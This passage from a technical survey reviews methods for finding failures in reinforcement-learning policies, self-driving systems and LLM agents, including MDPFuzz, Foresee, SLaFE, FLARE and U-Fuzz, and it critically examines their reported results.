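The cluster counts can't fall below two, because Kang and colleagues chose the number of clusters with a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are and is defined only for two or more. A result of 2.0 may therefore mean that the crashes had no clear groups. The researchers inspected four falls from two BipedalWalker clusters. In one cluster the robot lost its support at low speed and fell forwards, and in the other it tipped over backwards. So the clusters can separate real differences, but four examples are too few to tell how reliably they do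 so.

Kang and colleagues recommend combining fuzzers because different fuzzers found almost no crash-inducing seeds in common. The cluster results are better evidence for this advice than the lack of overlap is. If the comparison includes mutated starting states, even two runs of random testing would share almost no crash-inducing seeds, because random decimal numbers rarely match exactly.

### Other ways to choose a test

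MDPFuzz relies on mutation to find a dangerous starting state by chance. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) instead search for dangerous states before testing the policy. Their algorithm looks for a sequence of actions that completes the task and backtracks whenever it reaches a dead end. The states it backtracks to are called boundary states.

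In the braking example, a search that keeps the car at 20 metres per second will find that every action leads to a collision once the gap is below 25 metres. It then returns to the last state from which the car can still stop. The tester starts the policy near that state and checks whether it avoids a collision. Because the search has found a way to stop from that exact state, any collision that starts there must be avoidable. But the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and a search that can complete the task.

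Tappler and colleagues use fuzzing for a separate test of general performance. They generate varied action sequences, use them to bring the agent into states it may never have seen, and compare how well the agent does from those states with how well the generated sequences do. They applied both tests to agents playing Super Mario Bros.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm. Such an algorithm maintains a population of test cases, combines and mutates them, and keeps the most promising ones for the next round, as Mazouni and colleagues explain in their review. For the braking policy, it might combine the speed and gap from one case with the road users from another. STARLA also guides the search with a machine-learning model trained to predict which runs will fail.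 The model can guide the search before any run in the current population has failed, but it may fail to predict kinds of failure that were missing from its training data.

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. A second agent controls the disturbances during a run, such as how far a cyclist swerves at each step. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t, this agent tries to maximise

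Σₜ log p(xₜ), over runs that end in a failure

The agent receives a larger penalty for an extreme swerve than for a slight wobble because the swerve is less likely. MDPFuzz has no such penalty, so it does not favor collisions that could happen every day over those that require a very unlikely combination of events. The disturbances also act through the simulator's normal physics, which avoids the jumps caused by editing a state mid-run. But the tester needs a believable estimate of how likely each disturbance is. If that estimate understates the probability of sudden swerves, the search will avoid some of the most realistic collisions.

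### Tests that work on more than one policy

All these methods except parts of Tappler and colleagues' approach tailor their tests to a particular policy. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for test cases that are hard for policies in general. They ran each candidate on m different policies and gave it the score

difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail x) / m

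A test scored zero if every policy failed it, because it might have been impossible. The highest score therefore went to a test that all but one policy failed.

One source of candidates was MDPFuzz, which Betten and colleagues ran on simplified versions of four Atari games. The table shows how many of its failures they confirmed were avoidable, because at least one other policy passed the same test. It also shows how often a separate group of 20 strong policies failed those confirmed tests.

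| Game | MDPFuzz failures confirmed as avoidable | Average failure rate of 20 other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74% | 42% |
| Breakout | 63% | 24% |
| Seaquest | 89% | 50% |
| Space Invaders | 38% | 88% |

Pang and colleagues said that every crash in their experiments was avoidable, because they restricted the initial states and checked that those states were valid. The Atari results don't disprove this, since the games and the checks were different. The unconfirmed Atari failures may also have been avoidable. But more than 60% of the raw failures in Space Invaders would have been of uncertain value to a developer.

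The last column shows how far a failure carries over to other policies. In Breakout, the other policies passed about three quarters of these tests, so many of the failures were specific to the policy that MDPFuzz targeted. In Space Invaders, most of the confirmed failures came from tests that were hard for all the policies. Choosing tests by difficulty across 15 policies raised the failure rate by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game. Each extra policy added the same amount of simulation time but increased the difficulty of the tests by less than the one before.

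Choosing only the hardest tests may produce a set that mostly captures what one policy does well. In Asterix, the 2,500 hardest tests had an average failure rate of about 95%, and a single policy accounted for 91% of all the passes. When Betten and colleagues instead kept the hardest test for each kind of behaviour, the passes were spread almost evenly across the policies.

### Retraining on the failures

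Pang and colleagues used the crashes they found to repair the ACAS Xu networks. They hand-labelled 13,600 moments from crashing runs with actions that would have avoided the collision, added the same number from randomly sampled runs, and trained the networks further. Another 12 hours of fuzzing found 29 crashes, down from 139. The average reward on 3,000 ordinary starting states hardly changed (from 30.73 to 30.74). The drop in crashes is large, but it comes from one system, and the same fuzzer supplied both the training data and the final test. The repair also relied on people knowing the right action, which is much harder to determine for a walking robot.

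Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy without such labels. They mixed 10,000 steps from crashing runs with 90,000 ordinary ones, and sampled each crash step ten times as often as an ordinary one during training. They did this separately with each fuzzer's crashes, then fuzzed the new policies for another 12 hours. They also reran the 1,000 random tests, 16 of which the original policy had failed.

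| Source of the crashes | Crashes found by the same method, before and after | Change in crashes found by random testing | Failures in 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | 2,418 → 1,414 (−41.5%) | +15.1% | 19 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 → 7,203 (−19.5%) | −10.7% | 13 |
| G-Model | 773 → 664 (−14.1%) | +27.6% | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 → 75 (−11.8%) | −17.5% | 16 |
| Random testing | 4,399 → 4,044 (−8.1%) | −8.1% | 26 |
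| CureFuzz | 804 → 804 (0%) | +47.8% | 17 |

The policy retrained on QDFuzz's crashes improved the most when tested with QDFuzz itself. But random testing found 15% more crashes in it than in the original policy, and MDPFuzz found 31% more. The retraining seems to have fixed the situations that QDFuzz tends to find while making the policy worse in others.

Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes produced a policy in which all six methods found fewer crashes. The reductions range from 17.5% to 79.5% in the paper's text, but some in its table are as small as 2.0%. Kang and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of SeqDivFuzz's crashes. They may be right, but those crashes varied in their starting conditions rather than their trajectories, and six retrained policies are too few to separate the effect of variety from other differences between the tools.

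Retraining also introduced new failures. After training on MDPFuzz's crashes, the policy passed 12 of the 16 random tests it had previously failed but failed 9 it had previously passed, leaving 13 failures in 1,000 tests. The small changes in the last column are unreliable. For G-Model, the 1,000 tests suggest a slight improvement, but 12 hours of random testing found 28% more crashes. The longer campaign deserves more weight because it ran far more tests.

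The "before" counts are also lower than those in the main comparison, although both describe 12 hours of fuzzing the original BipedalWalker policy. QDFuzz's "before" count is 2,418 crashes, compared with an average of 7,330 in the main comparison. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which is much larger than the reduction credited to retraining.

Both teams also used the failures to train monitors that warn of a crash. Pang and colleagues' monitor looks for unusual neuron activations. It ranks an abnormal state as more suspicious than a normal one at least 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kang and colleagues trained theirs on observations and actions from BipedalWalker, and it classified 93% to 100% of samples correctly, even when the crashes came from a fuzzer not used in its training. But every crash sample consisted of the last 25 steps before the robot fell, while the normal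 samples came from random points in successful runs. The monitor may therefore have learned to recognise a robot that is already falling, when it could be too late to prevent the crash.

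## Finding failures in driving systems

The fuzzers described so far mostly tested a learned policy by itself. A self-driving car also needs software to interpret its sensors, work out its position and carry out the planned movement, and a fault in any of these parts can cause a collision. Fuzzing the whole system requires more detailed test cases and a different kind of feedback, and it produces many collisions caused by other vehicles.

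### Whole driving stacks and learned policies

*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical driving stack into four modules. Perception turns camera and laser readings into information about the surroundings, localisation finds the car's position, planning chooses a short path, and control turns that path into steering and speed commands. The braking policy in the running example receives the gap to the truck as a number. A full stack has to estimate that gap first, so it can hit the truck because it misread the image, planned badly or braked late.

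Baidu's open-source system, Apollo, is modular in this way. End-to-end systems use learned networks all the way from the sensors to the driving commands. InterFuser and TransFuser, two of the best performers on CARLA's public leaderboard, are end-to-end, although InterFuser also has a safety controller that limits what the network can do.

Tests of a policy alone often run in much simpler simulators, such as Highway-env, which has no cameras. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) simulates fog there by adding errors to the positions and speeds given to a driver that follows fixed rules. Letting the parts of the testing tool share results raised failures from 14 to 52 per 100 scenarios on a motorway but lowered them from 58 to 52 on a roundabout. Because this result didn't carry over from one road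 to another in the same simulator, it is weak evidence about a full stack. Such a test also can't show whether a real perception module would miss a pedestrian in fog.

### Encoding and mutating a scenario

A tool such as DriveFuzz, a fuzzer from 2022, builds a driving scenario from five parts:

- **Map:** the roads, lanes, crossings and traffic lights.
- **Mission:** where the ego vehicle starts and where it has to go.
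- **Actors:** the other vehicles and pedestrians, with their positions and movements.
- **Road surface:** for example, a puddle that reduces the tyres' grip.
- **Weather:** rain, fog, cloud and the angle of the sun.

The actors need the most detail because they move throughout the run. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each vehicle with two lists, which give its speed and its manoeuvre (straight, left lane change or right lane change) for each second. A ten-second scene with two other cars therefore has 40 entries. A mutation might raise a car's speed in the sixth second from 10 to 15 metres per second, or replace "straight" with "left".

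Careless mutations quickly produce impossible scenes, such as two cars in the same place. AutoFuzz, another fuzzer from the early 2020s, avoids this by generating scenarios from a grammar that describes what the simulator's programming interface accepts. Chen and colleagues keep speeds between zero and the speed limit, and their cars ignore impossible instructions, such as a move to the right from the rightmost lane. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, sometimes swap one car model for another after checking that the new one fits between its neighbours. They also place vehicles slightly above the road and let them drop, because CARLA's maps contain invisible objects that would otherwise register as collisions.

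These checks show only that the simulator can run the scenario. A car can speed up by 5 metres per second in one second, slow down by as much in the next, and still pass the speed check, but few drivers would do this. It is even harder to ensure that the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision.

### What replaces code coverage

AV-Fuzzer, from 2020, uses the distance between vehicles as feedback. Its genetic algorithm treats the surrounding vehicles' movements as genes and is more likely to pick scenarios as parents when another car comes closer to the ego vehicle. When the scenarios become too similar, it restarts from random ones. Like reward in MDPFuzz, distance can measure gradual progress before any collision happens. But Chen and colleagues found that in 100 consecutive search steps, AV-Fuzzer's collisions were nearly all of one type, because it kept generating scenarios from the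 same few close encounters.

DriveFuzz widened both the oracle and the feedback. Its oracles come from real traffic rules as well as collisions, and it guides the search with measures of driving quality calculated from the vehicle's physical state. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take a scenario and mutate it, for example by moving an actor or adding rain.
2. Run the whole driving system through the mission in the simulator.
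3. Report a failure if the car collides or breaks a traffic rule.
4. Otherwise, score how well the car drove, and favour the scenarios with the worst driving for further mutation.

Suppose the ego vehicle stops 10 metres from the truck in two runs. In one it brakes smoothly, and in the other it brakes hard and skids on a wet patch. A search guided only by distance would rate the runs equally, but one guided by driving quality would pick out the second. Measuring driving quality also requires no access to the system's code, so it works for both modular and end-to-end systems. However, hard braking is sometimes the right response. If a child runs into the road, a car that stops sharply would score worse on driving quality than one that failed to detect the child and passed a metre away.

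AutoFuzz guides its search with a neural network, which it trains on the results so far and uses to choose and mutate scenarios that are likely to cause new kinds of traffic violation.

Each of these signals leads towards some failures and away from others. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, present SLaFE, which uses a language model to translate traffic laws into forbidden regions, such as a crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it. It then scores a scenario by

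(area the car can reach inside the forbidden region) / (all the area the car can reach)

If the car can currently reach 80 square metres of road and 20 of them lie on the crosswalk, the score is 0.25. SLaFE raises the score by placing vehicles on the car's legal routes and clearing the path to the forbidden region.

Liu and colleagues gave each of seven tools three hours of computing time to make Apollo break ten traffic laws. SLaFE made it break all ten, and VioHawk, an earlier region-based tool, made it break nine. AutoFuzz managed only the red-light law, and AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz managed none. The comparison didn't count collisions, so it doesn't show that the older fuzzers are bad at finding them. Four of the ten laws concern parking, and a search for collisions or rough driving is unlikely to make a car park too close to a stop sign. SLaFE's reported time of 5.1 minutes per law, against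 VioHawk's 9.0, also makes it look faster than it was, because timing for each law started only when SLaFE had broken the previous one.

### Fuzzing around near misses

Driving simulations are slow, and most runs end safely. According to Naziri and Stocco, earlier experiments produced one violation every 19 minutes with DriveFuzz and one failure every 20 simulations with AV-Fuzzer. Their tool, Foresee, tries to get more out of the safe runs by looking for moments when a collision nearly happened:

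1. Run a route that the system completes without a failure, and record how everything moved.
2. List the vehicles that came within 10 metres of the ego vehicle and the pedestrians that came within 50.
3. Check which of them crossed the ego vehicle's path. For the others, alter the ego vehicle's speed and turning rate slightly and check whether it would then have passed within 2 metres.
4. Rank these moments by risk and keep up to four.
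5. Cut a short clip around each moment, and start the simulation from there.
6. Run four variants of the clip, in which the nearest vehicle becomes a different model or steers at a random angle.

In one example, a slow car doesn't reach the ego vehicle's path in time to collide. Foresee replaces it with a faster model, and the two cars crash.

Naziri and Stocco tested this on 103 routes that InterFuser had completed safely and 111 that TransFuser had completed safely. They compared it with choosing moments at random and with SelfOracle, which looks for unfamiliar camera images. All three methods used the same clips and mutations, so they differed only in how they chose moments. The table shows the average number of collisions over three repeats, with ten-second clips and up to four moments per route.

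| How the tool chose moments | InterFuser | TransFuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |

The headline result of 128.7% more failures than random choice comes from the totals. The gain was 187% on InterFuser but only 37% on TransFuser, where the effect size was very small. On TransFuser, a simpler rule that took nearby road users in order of appearance found more collisions than Foresee (34 against 28), but it examined 384 moments instead of 179.

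Foresee found only 40% of the roughly 233 collisions that fuzzing around every second of InterFuser's routes exposed. But it found 14.6 collisions per hour, compared with 3.5 for the exhaustive search.

Foresee restarts from the middle of a run, which Pang and colleagues avoided for the sake of realism. It saves the other vehicles' location, direction and model but not their speed, so a clip can differ from the original run before Foresee has mutated anything. Naziri and Stocco draw the steering angle from the whole range that CARLA accepts, from full left to full right, though they call the steering changes slight. About three quarters of Foresee's collisions in the table were side impacts with other vehicles. The tool may have steered some of those vehicles into the ego vehicle, but the study sorts collisions by what the car hit and where, not by who caused them.

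The failures in Apollo are more convincing as faults in the system. Foresee found 30 failures in 144 tests, and in 21 of those failures the car hit a fixed object. When a neighbouring car edged into its lane, Apollo planned a sharp swerve, and the control module over-corrected. The car weaved more and more widely until it left its lane and hit an object such as a wall or pole, which perception didn't always detect in time. Testing the planner alone would not have revealed this chain of events.

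Naziri and Stocco also ran Foresee on routes where DriveFuzz had found nothing. For InterFuser, DriveFuzz found 18 failures in its first round and 15 in its second, and Foresee added 31. For TransFuser, DriveFuzz found 37 in two rounds and Foresee added 17. The two tools seem to complement each other, but DriveFuzz was still finding failures in its second round. Using Foresee's extra simulations for a third round of DriveFuzz would have shown how much of the gain came from testing for longer.

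### Searching for conflicts before collisions

AV-Fuzzer tends to find the same collision repeatedly. To address this, Chen and colleagues first search for conflicts, which are much more common than collisions. Two vehicles are in conflict if they reach the same place within three seconds of each other.

In the first stage, a genetic algorithm tries to fit as many conflicts as possible into one scenario. It looks for vehicles that pass through the same place up to 15 seconds apart and brings their arrival times closer. The other car drives 1 metre per second faster for the whole approach if the ego vehicle arrives first, and 1 metre per second slower if the ego vehicle arrives second.

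The second stage starts from the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions through larger changes in speed close to the meeting point. If Δtᵢ is the time between the two arrivals in conflict i, and N is the number of conflicts, the score is

F = (1/N) Σᵢ (3 − Δtᵢ) + (3 − Δt_min)

Suppose a scenario has two conflicts, with arrivals 2 seconds and 0.5 seconds apart. The first term is the average of 1 and 2.5, which is 1.75. The second term is 2.5, so the score is 4.25. The second term keeps the search focused on the most dangerous conflict, while the first also counts the others.

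The researchers tested Apollo on a straight road with two other vehicles. Each method had 1,600 search steps and three runs. MOSAT, the other baseline, mutates whole driving patterns instead of single actions.

| Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Steps to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |
| Conflict search, then collision search | 310 | 11 | 12 |
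| Collision search only | 197 | 7 | not reported |
| Collision search only, with random mutations | 123 | 4 | not reported |

The full method and AV-Fuzzer found almost the same number of collisions, but the full method found more than twice as many types. The last two rows suggest that the conflict stage and the targeted mutations both contributed. The full method found only about two more types than MOSAT on average, and its own runs ranged from 9 to 12 types.

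These counts also depend on how the researchers sorted the collisions into types, which they did by eye, according to the vehicles' paths and actions. One type is a sideswipe with a car straddling the centre line, and in another the ego vehicle hits a car that has just overtaken a stopped one. A developer can learn more from these types than from a count of distinct starting states, but two types may still result from the same fault. In both of these cases, Apollo might have misjudged where the other car was.

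### Collisions that another car caused

A search that rewards collisions will find scenarios in which other cars drive recklessly, because the easiest way to make a careful car crash is to hit it from behind or from the side. Such crashes reveal nothing about how the careful car drives. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by recording only collisions that they attribute to the ego vehicle, the car being tested. When the ego vehicle conflicts with another car in the same lane, they mutate the other car only if it is in front.

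Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, build the restriction into the attacker's reward. They train another vehicle by reinforcement learning to threaten the ego vehicle, and they divide the road ahead of the ego vehicle into three regions. In the danger region, the ego vehicle can't avoid a collision even by braking at once. In the boundary region, it has to brake hard within its reaction time. In the safety region, gentle braking is enough. If the other vehicle keeps a constant speed, the formula for the danger distance simplifies to

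d = (v_ego − v_other)² / (2a)

where a is the ego vehicle's maximum deceleration, set at 4 metres per second squared. If the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second and the other at 20, the danger region extends 12.5 metres ahead. With the reaction time of 0.3 seconds used in the experiments, the boundary region ends at about 17 metres. The reward raises the weight of the boundary region, so that the attacker leaves the ego vehicle just enough time to react.

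The system under test was a learned policy in Highway-env, not a full driving stack. Yang and colleagues count a collision as valid if the ego vehicle ran into the other car. In 1,000 scenarios, AuthSim produced 287 collisions, of which 270 (94%) were valid. An attacker rewarded for a short time to collision produced 290, of which 222 (77%) were valid. Collisions in which the other car drove into the ego vehicle therefore fell from 68 with that attacker to 17 with AuthSim.

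But the car that runs into another isn't always at fault. Of the 270 valid collisions, 232 followed a lane change by the other vehicle. On average, that vehicle touched the lane marking 7.22 metres from the ego vehicle and was hit 0.75 seconds later. If these averages are typical and the distance is measured from bumper to bumper, the gap closed at about 9.6 metres per second. At that speed difference, AuthSim's danger region is 11.6 metres long, which is more than the 7.22 metres available, so braking alone could not have prevented the collision.

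AuthSim still left more time than the other attackers, whose averages ranged from 0.49 to 0.63 seconds. Its attacks were less extreme, but that doesn't show that the collisions were avoidable. To show that, a tester would have to find a planner or another policy that gets through the same cut-in safely, as in the work on avoidable failures described earlier.

### Removing one vehicle at a time

Once a fuzzer has found a collision, most of the vehicles in the scene may have nothing to do with it. Shaw and colleagues define scenario simplification as finding a minimal subset of the scene's elements with which the failure still occurs. They describe a method by Arcaini, Zhang and Ishikawa (2022) that does this for vehicles:

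1. Remove one vehicle other than the ego vehicle.
2. Run the scenario again.
3. If the failure still occurs, leave the vehicle out. If not, put it back.
4. Repeat with the next vehicle.

Suppose a driving system hits a stationary truck in a scene with a cyclist, an oncoming van and two parked cars. The collision still happens if the developer removes the van and both parked cars, but not if they remove the cyclist. The developer now has a scene with only the truck and the cyclist, and can check what the system did when it detected the cyclist.

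Shaw and colleagues point out that a vehicle that never came near the ego vehicle may have delayed another that did. Deleting every vehicle that stayed far away is therefore unsafe, so the tester has to rerun the scene after each removal. Because of the randomness described earlier, one rerun may not be enough.

Reducing a failure can take fewer simulations than finding it. One pass over four road users takes four more simulations if each reduced scenario runs once, while AV-Fuzzer needed about 20 to find a failure. Even so, researchers have rarely studied such reduction. Shaw and colleagues screened the 2,000 most relevant results of a search covering January 2015 to February 2025 and found only 15 papers on debugging driving systems. Of the four that simplify scenarios, two (Arcaini's method and a tool called ROCAS) remove road users, and two cut the recording down to the relevant moments.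 The search may have missed testing papers that shrink their failures as an extra step, but work on finding failures is still much more common. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 papers on testing end-to-end driving systems, 16 of which generate critical scenarios. It covers testing rather than debugging, so it would not necessarily have included work on reduction.

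### What a car company could adopt

Song and colleagues presented those 17 papers to 21 practitioners at one car company, with a short rule for each paper on what the method does and when to use it. The practitioners considered most of the approaches relevant, and the company already uses some of the techniques, such as estimating the probability of rare failures by sampling progressively more dangerous traffic situations.

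They particularly valued CCTest, which calculates the hardest situations that a car should still be able to handle, given its speed and braking distance. They said that differences in performance are clearest near this limit. The calculation also shows in advance that a safe response exists, which avoids much of the argument about blame. Another method places a misleading pattern on a pedestrian's clothing. This matched a problem they had already seen, in which perception missed a person because of the colour of their clothes.

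The practitioners found AutoFuzz promising but hard to adopt. Many of the company's scenarios come from recorded drives, and its tools can't yet search or modify all of them freely or run arbitrary simulations at scale. This would probably hinder both fuzzers and shrinkers that remove vehicles, because both need to change scenarios. The practitioners also worried that methods that chain several models and tools would take considerable engineering to connect to their existing systems.

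The other common objection was a lack of realism. The practitioners doubted that altering individual pixels across a video represents anything a camera would record, and they found some scenarios from reinforcement-learning attackers hard to interpret. They also asked for a common framework for comparing methods. This would help in comparing results like those above, because each team used its own scenarios, driving systems and definition of a valid collision.

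These opinions come from one company and are based on summaries of the methods rather than on trying the tools. The practitioners' priorities also differed from the researchers'. When five practitioners rated 12 open questions, two tied for first place: how the move to end-to-end systems changes testing, and how to argue that testing of such a system is complete. Song and colleagues found only one paper relevant to the second question. Its method generates variations of recorded driving situations to cover more situations, but the practitioners still did not know what level of coverage to aim for or how much was achievable.

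## Finding failures in LLM agents

An agent built on a large language model receives its task in ordinary language and works by calling tools, which are programs that read files, search the web or send email. The model only produces text. The surrounding code, called the harness, gives the model its instructions, runs the tool calls in the model's output and returns the results, until the model produces a final answer. Testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

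### What a test case contains

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to save the notes from Tuesday's meeting as notes.txt and email a summary to Priya. That sentence is only part of the test case. The tester also fixes:

- **Files:** the meeting transcript, and perhaps an older notes.txt.
- **Memory:** facts stored from earlier conversations, such as Priya's address.
- **Tool results:** for example, a "disk full" error when the agent tries to save.
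- **Configuration:** the model, its standing instructions, the tools it may use, and its temperature, which controls how random its output is.

*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026), a framework for security tests, defines a test case in much the same way. Each test case consists of a procedure for setting up the workspace, a script of user messages, a plan for altering messages or tool results, and the risk to check for. The plan ties an altered result to a kind of tool call, not to a moment in the run. For example, the office assistant would receive "disk full" whenever it tried to save notes.txt, whether that was its second action or its tenth. The tester can therefore interfere in the middle of a run without breaking its continuity, which is hard to do in a traffic scene. But the error won't appear if the agent doesn't try to save the file.

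Here are three properties that a tester could check on every run:

1. The agent never reports a file as saved unless the file exists, with the new content, when the run ends.
2. If memory holds both an old and a new value for a fact, the agent uses the new one, so the summary goes to Priya's current address.
3. The agent emails only people the user named.

A short program can check the second and third properties against the log of tool calls. The first is harder to check because the program has to detect claims that can be worded in many ways, such as "Saved!" or "You'll find everything in notes.txt". An agent that saves nothing also satisfies the first property if it says nothing about the file, so the tester needs a separate check that the agent completed the task.

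### Extracting a specification from the code

Writing such properties by hand for every agent is slow. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, present a fuzzer that derives them from source code. It tests applications in which several LLM agents work together, such as ShortsMaker, where a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director produce short videos. FLARE works as follows:

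1. **Specification.** An LLM reads the agents' prompts, tool descriptions and communication rules. It writes down what each agent should do, which tools it should call, which agents depend on each other, and how the run should end.
2. **Behaviour space.** An LLM lists the tasks each agent can perform and every legal order in which the agents can speak. If ShortsMaker's agents speak in a fixed order, there is one legal order. If they can speak freely, there are two, because the voice actor and the graphic designer can swap places.
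3. **Mutation.** FLARE picks a test case and may change one agent's model or temperature. If the speaking order is free, it may also change the order in which the agents start out.
4. **Feedback.** An LLM matches the log of the run to the listed behaviours. If the run covered something new, FLARE becomes more likely to reuse that test case and that kind of mutation.
5. **Judging.** When time runs out, one LLM looks for violations of the specification in the logs and a second reviews its findings. They exchange views until they agree or reach a limit.

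ShortsMaker had a fault that a crash check would miss. Its settings didn't let any agent speak twice in a row, so the director couldn't end the run after producing the video, and the agents looped.

FLARE varies the agents but never mutates the task text, because a different task would have a different right outcome and the specification might no longer apply. If an agent fails only after FLARE has replaced its model, its developers may never use the configuration that failed. A driving fuzzer would have the same problem if it swapped the car's braking policy and then reported a collision. FLARE's published failure counts don't separate failures that appear only after such a change from failures under the original settings.

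The judges also work from a shortened log, which keeps only excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of each agent's text output. They can't see a false report that a file was saved if the report falls outside those excerpts.

### What FLARE's coverage measures

Hui and colleagues ran FLARE on 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines of code. They measured inter-agent coverage, the share of legal speaking orders that occurred, and intra-agent coverage, the share of listed behaviours that occurred. FLARE reached 96.9% inter-agent coverage, against 87.4% for the best baseline. Its intra-agent coverage was 91.1% according to the paper's abstract and 91.4% according to its results table.

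One baseline, LLM-Fuzzer, varies the user's request. The other two, Frelatage and PythonFuzz, are fuzzers for ordinary Python programs.

| Tool | Intra-agent coverage | Intra-agent coverage, normal behaviours only | Crashes | Agent-specific failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 91.4% | 100% | 5 | 56 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 90.1% | 100% | 6 | none reported |
| Frelatage | 82.1% | 97.3% | 4 | none reported |
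| PythonFuzz | 79.1% | 94.0% | 2 | none reported |

FLARE reported 61 failures, according to the tables in its paper: 25 failures to carry out a task properly, 16 tool failures, 11 failures to end the run correctly, 4 violations of the speaking order and 5 crashes. The paper gives this total in one place, but in another it gives 56, which leaves out the crashes, and in a third it gives 61 plus 5 crashes, which counts them twice.

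LLM-Fuzzer came within about a point of FLARE on intra-agent coverage but reported none of the agent-specific failures. However, the baselines had no judges and could report only crashes, so their runs may have contained dozens of agent-specific failures. The result is therefore weak evidence that intra-agent coverage has little to do with finding failures. Running FLARE's judges on LLM-Fuzzer's logs would have shown how much of the difference came from the search and how much from the judging.

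The tools nearly tied, and the measure could barely distinguish them because both covered every normal behaviour. The remaining items on the list were malfunctions, such as an agent producing nothing for three turns, continuing after the job is done, or drifting from its assigned task. A system that never malfunctioned would therefore score below 100%, and the fuzzer could raise the score only by making the system malfunction. Hui and colleagues attribute the tie to the simplicity of current applications, whose agents often have a single task that any ordinary run exercises.

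The score also depends on the LLM that writes the list. For the application Financial Reporter, the four tools scored 95%, 86.7%, 92.3% and 94.1%. Lists of 20, 15, 13 and 17 behaviours could produce these scores, but no single list of up to 100 behaviours could produce all four, so the tools seem to have been scored against different lists. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE, intra-agent coverage fell from 91.4% to 81.6%, while agent-specific failures rose from 56 to 67. Because changing the model moved coverage by about ten points, a one-point gap between tools means little.

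Hui and colleagues attribute the extra failures to Gemini's better reasoning, but more false alarms would also raise the count. Three of them checked the specifications by hand and found 61 of 64 parts correct. They don't describe a similar check of the reported failures.

### Mutations with a known right answer

The metamorphic relations described earlier let a tester change a task safely because the change has a known effect on the right answer. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that store facts between conversations. Its fuzzer, U-Fuzz, treats a test case as a pair (M, q), where M is the content of the memory and q is a question. Each mutation changes only one of the two.

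| Mutation | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | "Melanie's pets' names" becomes "the names of Melanie's pets" | Same answer |
| Ask about another stored fact | Where Emma lives becomes where Bob lives | Bob's home |
| Ask about something not stored | A project's owner becomes its budget code | No factual answer |
| Update a fact | Emma moves from Chicago to Seattle | Seattle |
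| Delete a fact | Remove the record of Emma's home | No factual answer |
| Change something unrelated | Add that Bob prefers skiing | Emma's home as before |

U-Fuzz checks each mutation before running it, using records of what the memory contains. It doesn't ask the agent whether it remembers the change, because the check would then rely on the behaviour being tested. Whether or not a test case caused a failure, U-Fuzz keeps it for further mutation if the agent retrieved a memory not yet reached in that round, or a new combination or ranking of memories.

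The comparison included a coverage-guided fuzzer that looked only for newly reached memories and an unguided LLM that generated and chose its own mutations. The table shows the average number of unique failures in 8,000 executions on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, with the share of memories reached in brackets.

| Memory system | Unguided LLM | Coverage-guided | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 22.0 (47%) | 27.7 (59%) | 45.3 (62%) |
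| A-Mem | 29.7 (39%) | 31.3 (54%) | 73.3 (55%) |
| Graphiti | 27.3 (35%) | 30.3 (47%) | 62.0 (46%) |
| MemOS | 26.0 (45%) | 30.0 (65%) | 53.7 (67%) |

The coverage-guided fuzzer reached 12 to 20 percentage points more of the memories than the unguided LLM but found only about 2 to 6 more failures. On a second set of conversations, coverage guidance raised the share of Mem0's memories reached from 42% to 60%, but the number of failures found fell from 26 to 25. U-Fuzz found 1.6 to 2.3 times as many failures as the coverage-guided fuzzer while reaching almost the same share of memories.

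This resembles the line of code that divides by a variable. Retrieving Emma's address once shows only that one wording of the question works with one state of the memory. The failure may occur only with a different wording, or after an update that leaves the old address ranked first. On Graphiti, a version of U-Fuzz that changed only the memory found 51 failures while reaching 42% of the memories. That was more failures than the coverage-guided fuzzer found, even though it reached fewer memories.

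Some of these failures wouldn't affect a user. After an update, U-Fuzz reports a failure if the old fact ranks above the new one, even if the agent then gives the right answer. Meng and colleagues also ran tests with the rankings hidden, so that failures could be detected only from the agent's responses. U-Fuzz still found more failures than random mutation or the unguided LLM, so its advantage doesn't come entirely from the stricter definition of failure.

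### Covering the states of the tools

Besides an agent's memory, a tester can try to cover the states of its tools. In the office example, the folder may be read-only, the disk may be full, and notes.txt may already exist. These three conditions give eight combinations. If every test saves a new file successfully, the tests cover only one combination, however many tasks they include, and can't show whether the agent would report a failed save as a success.

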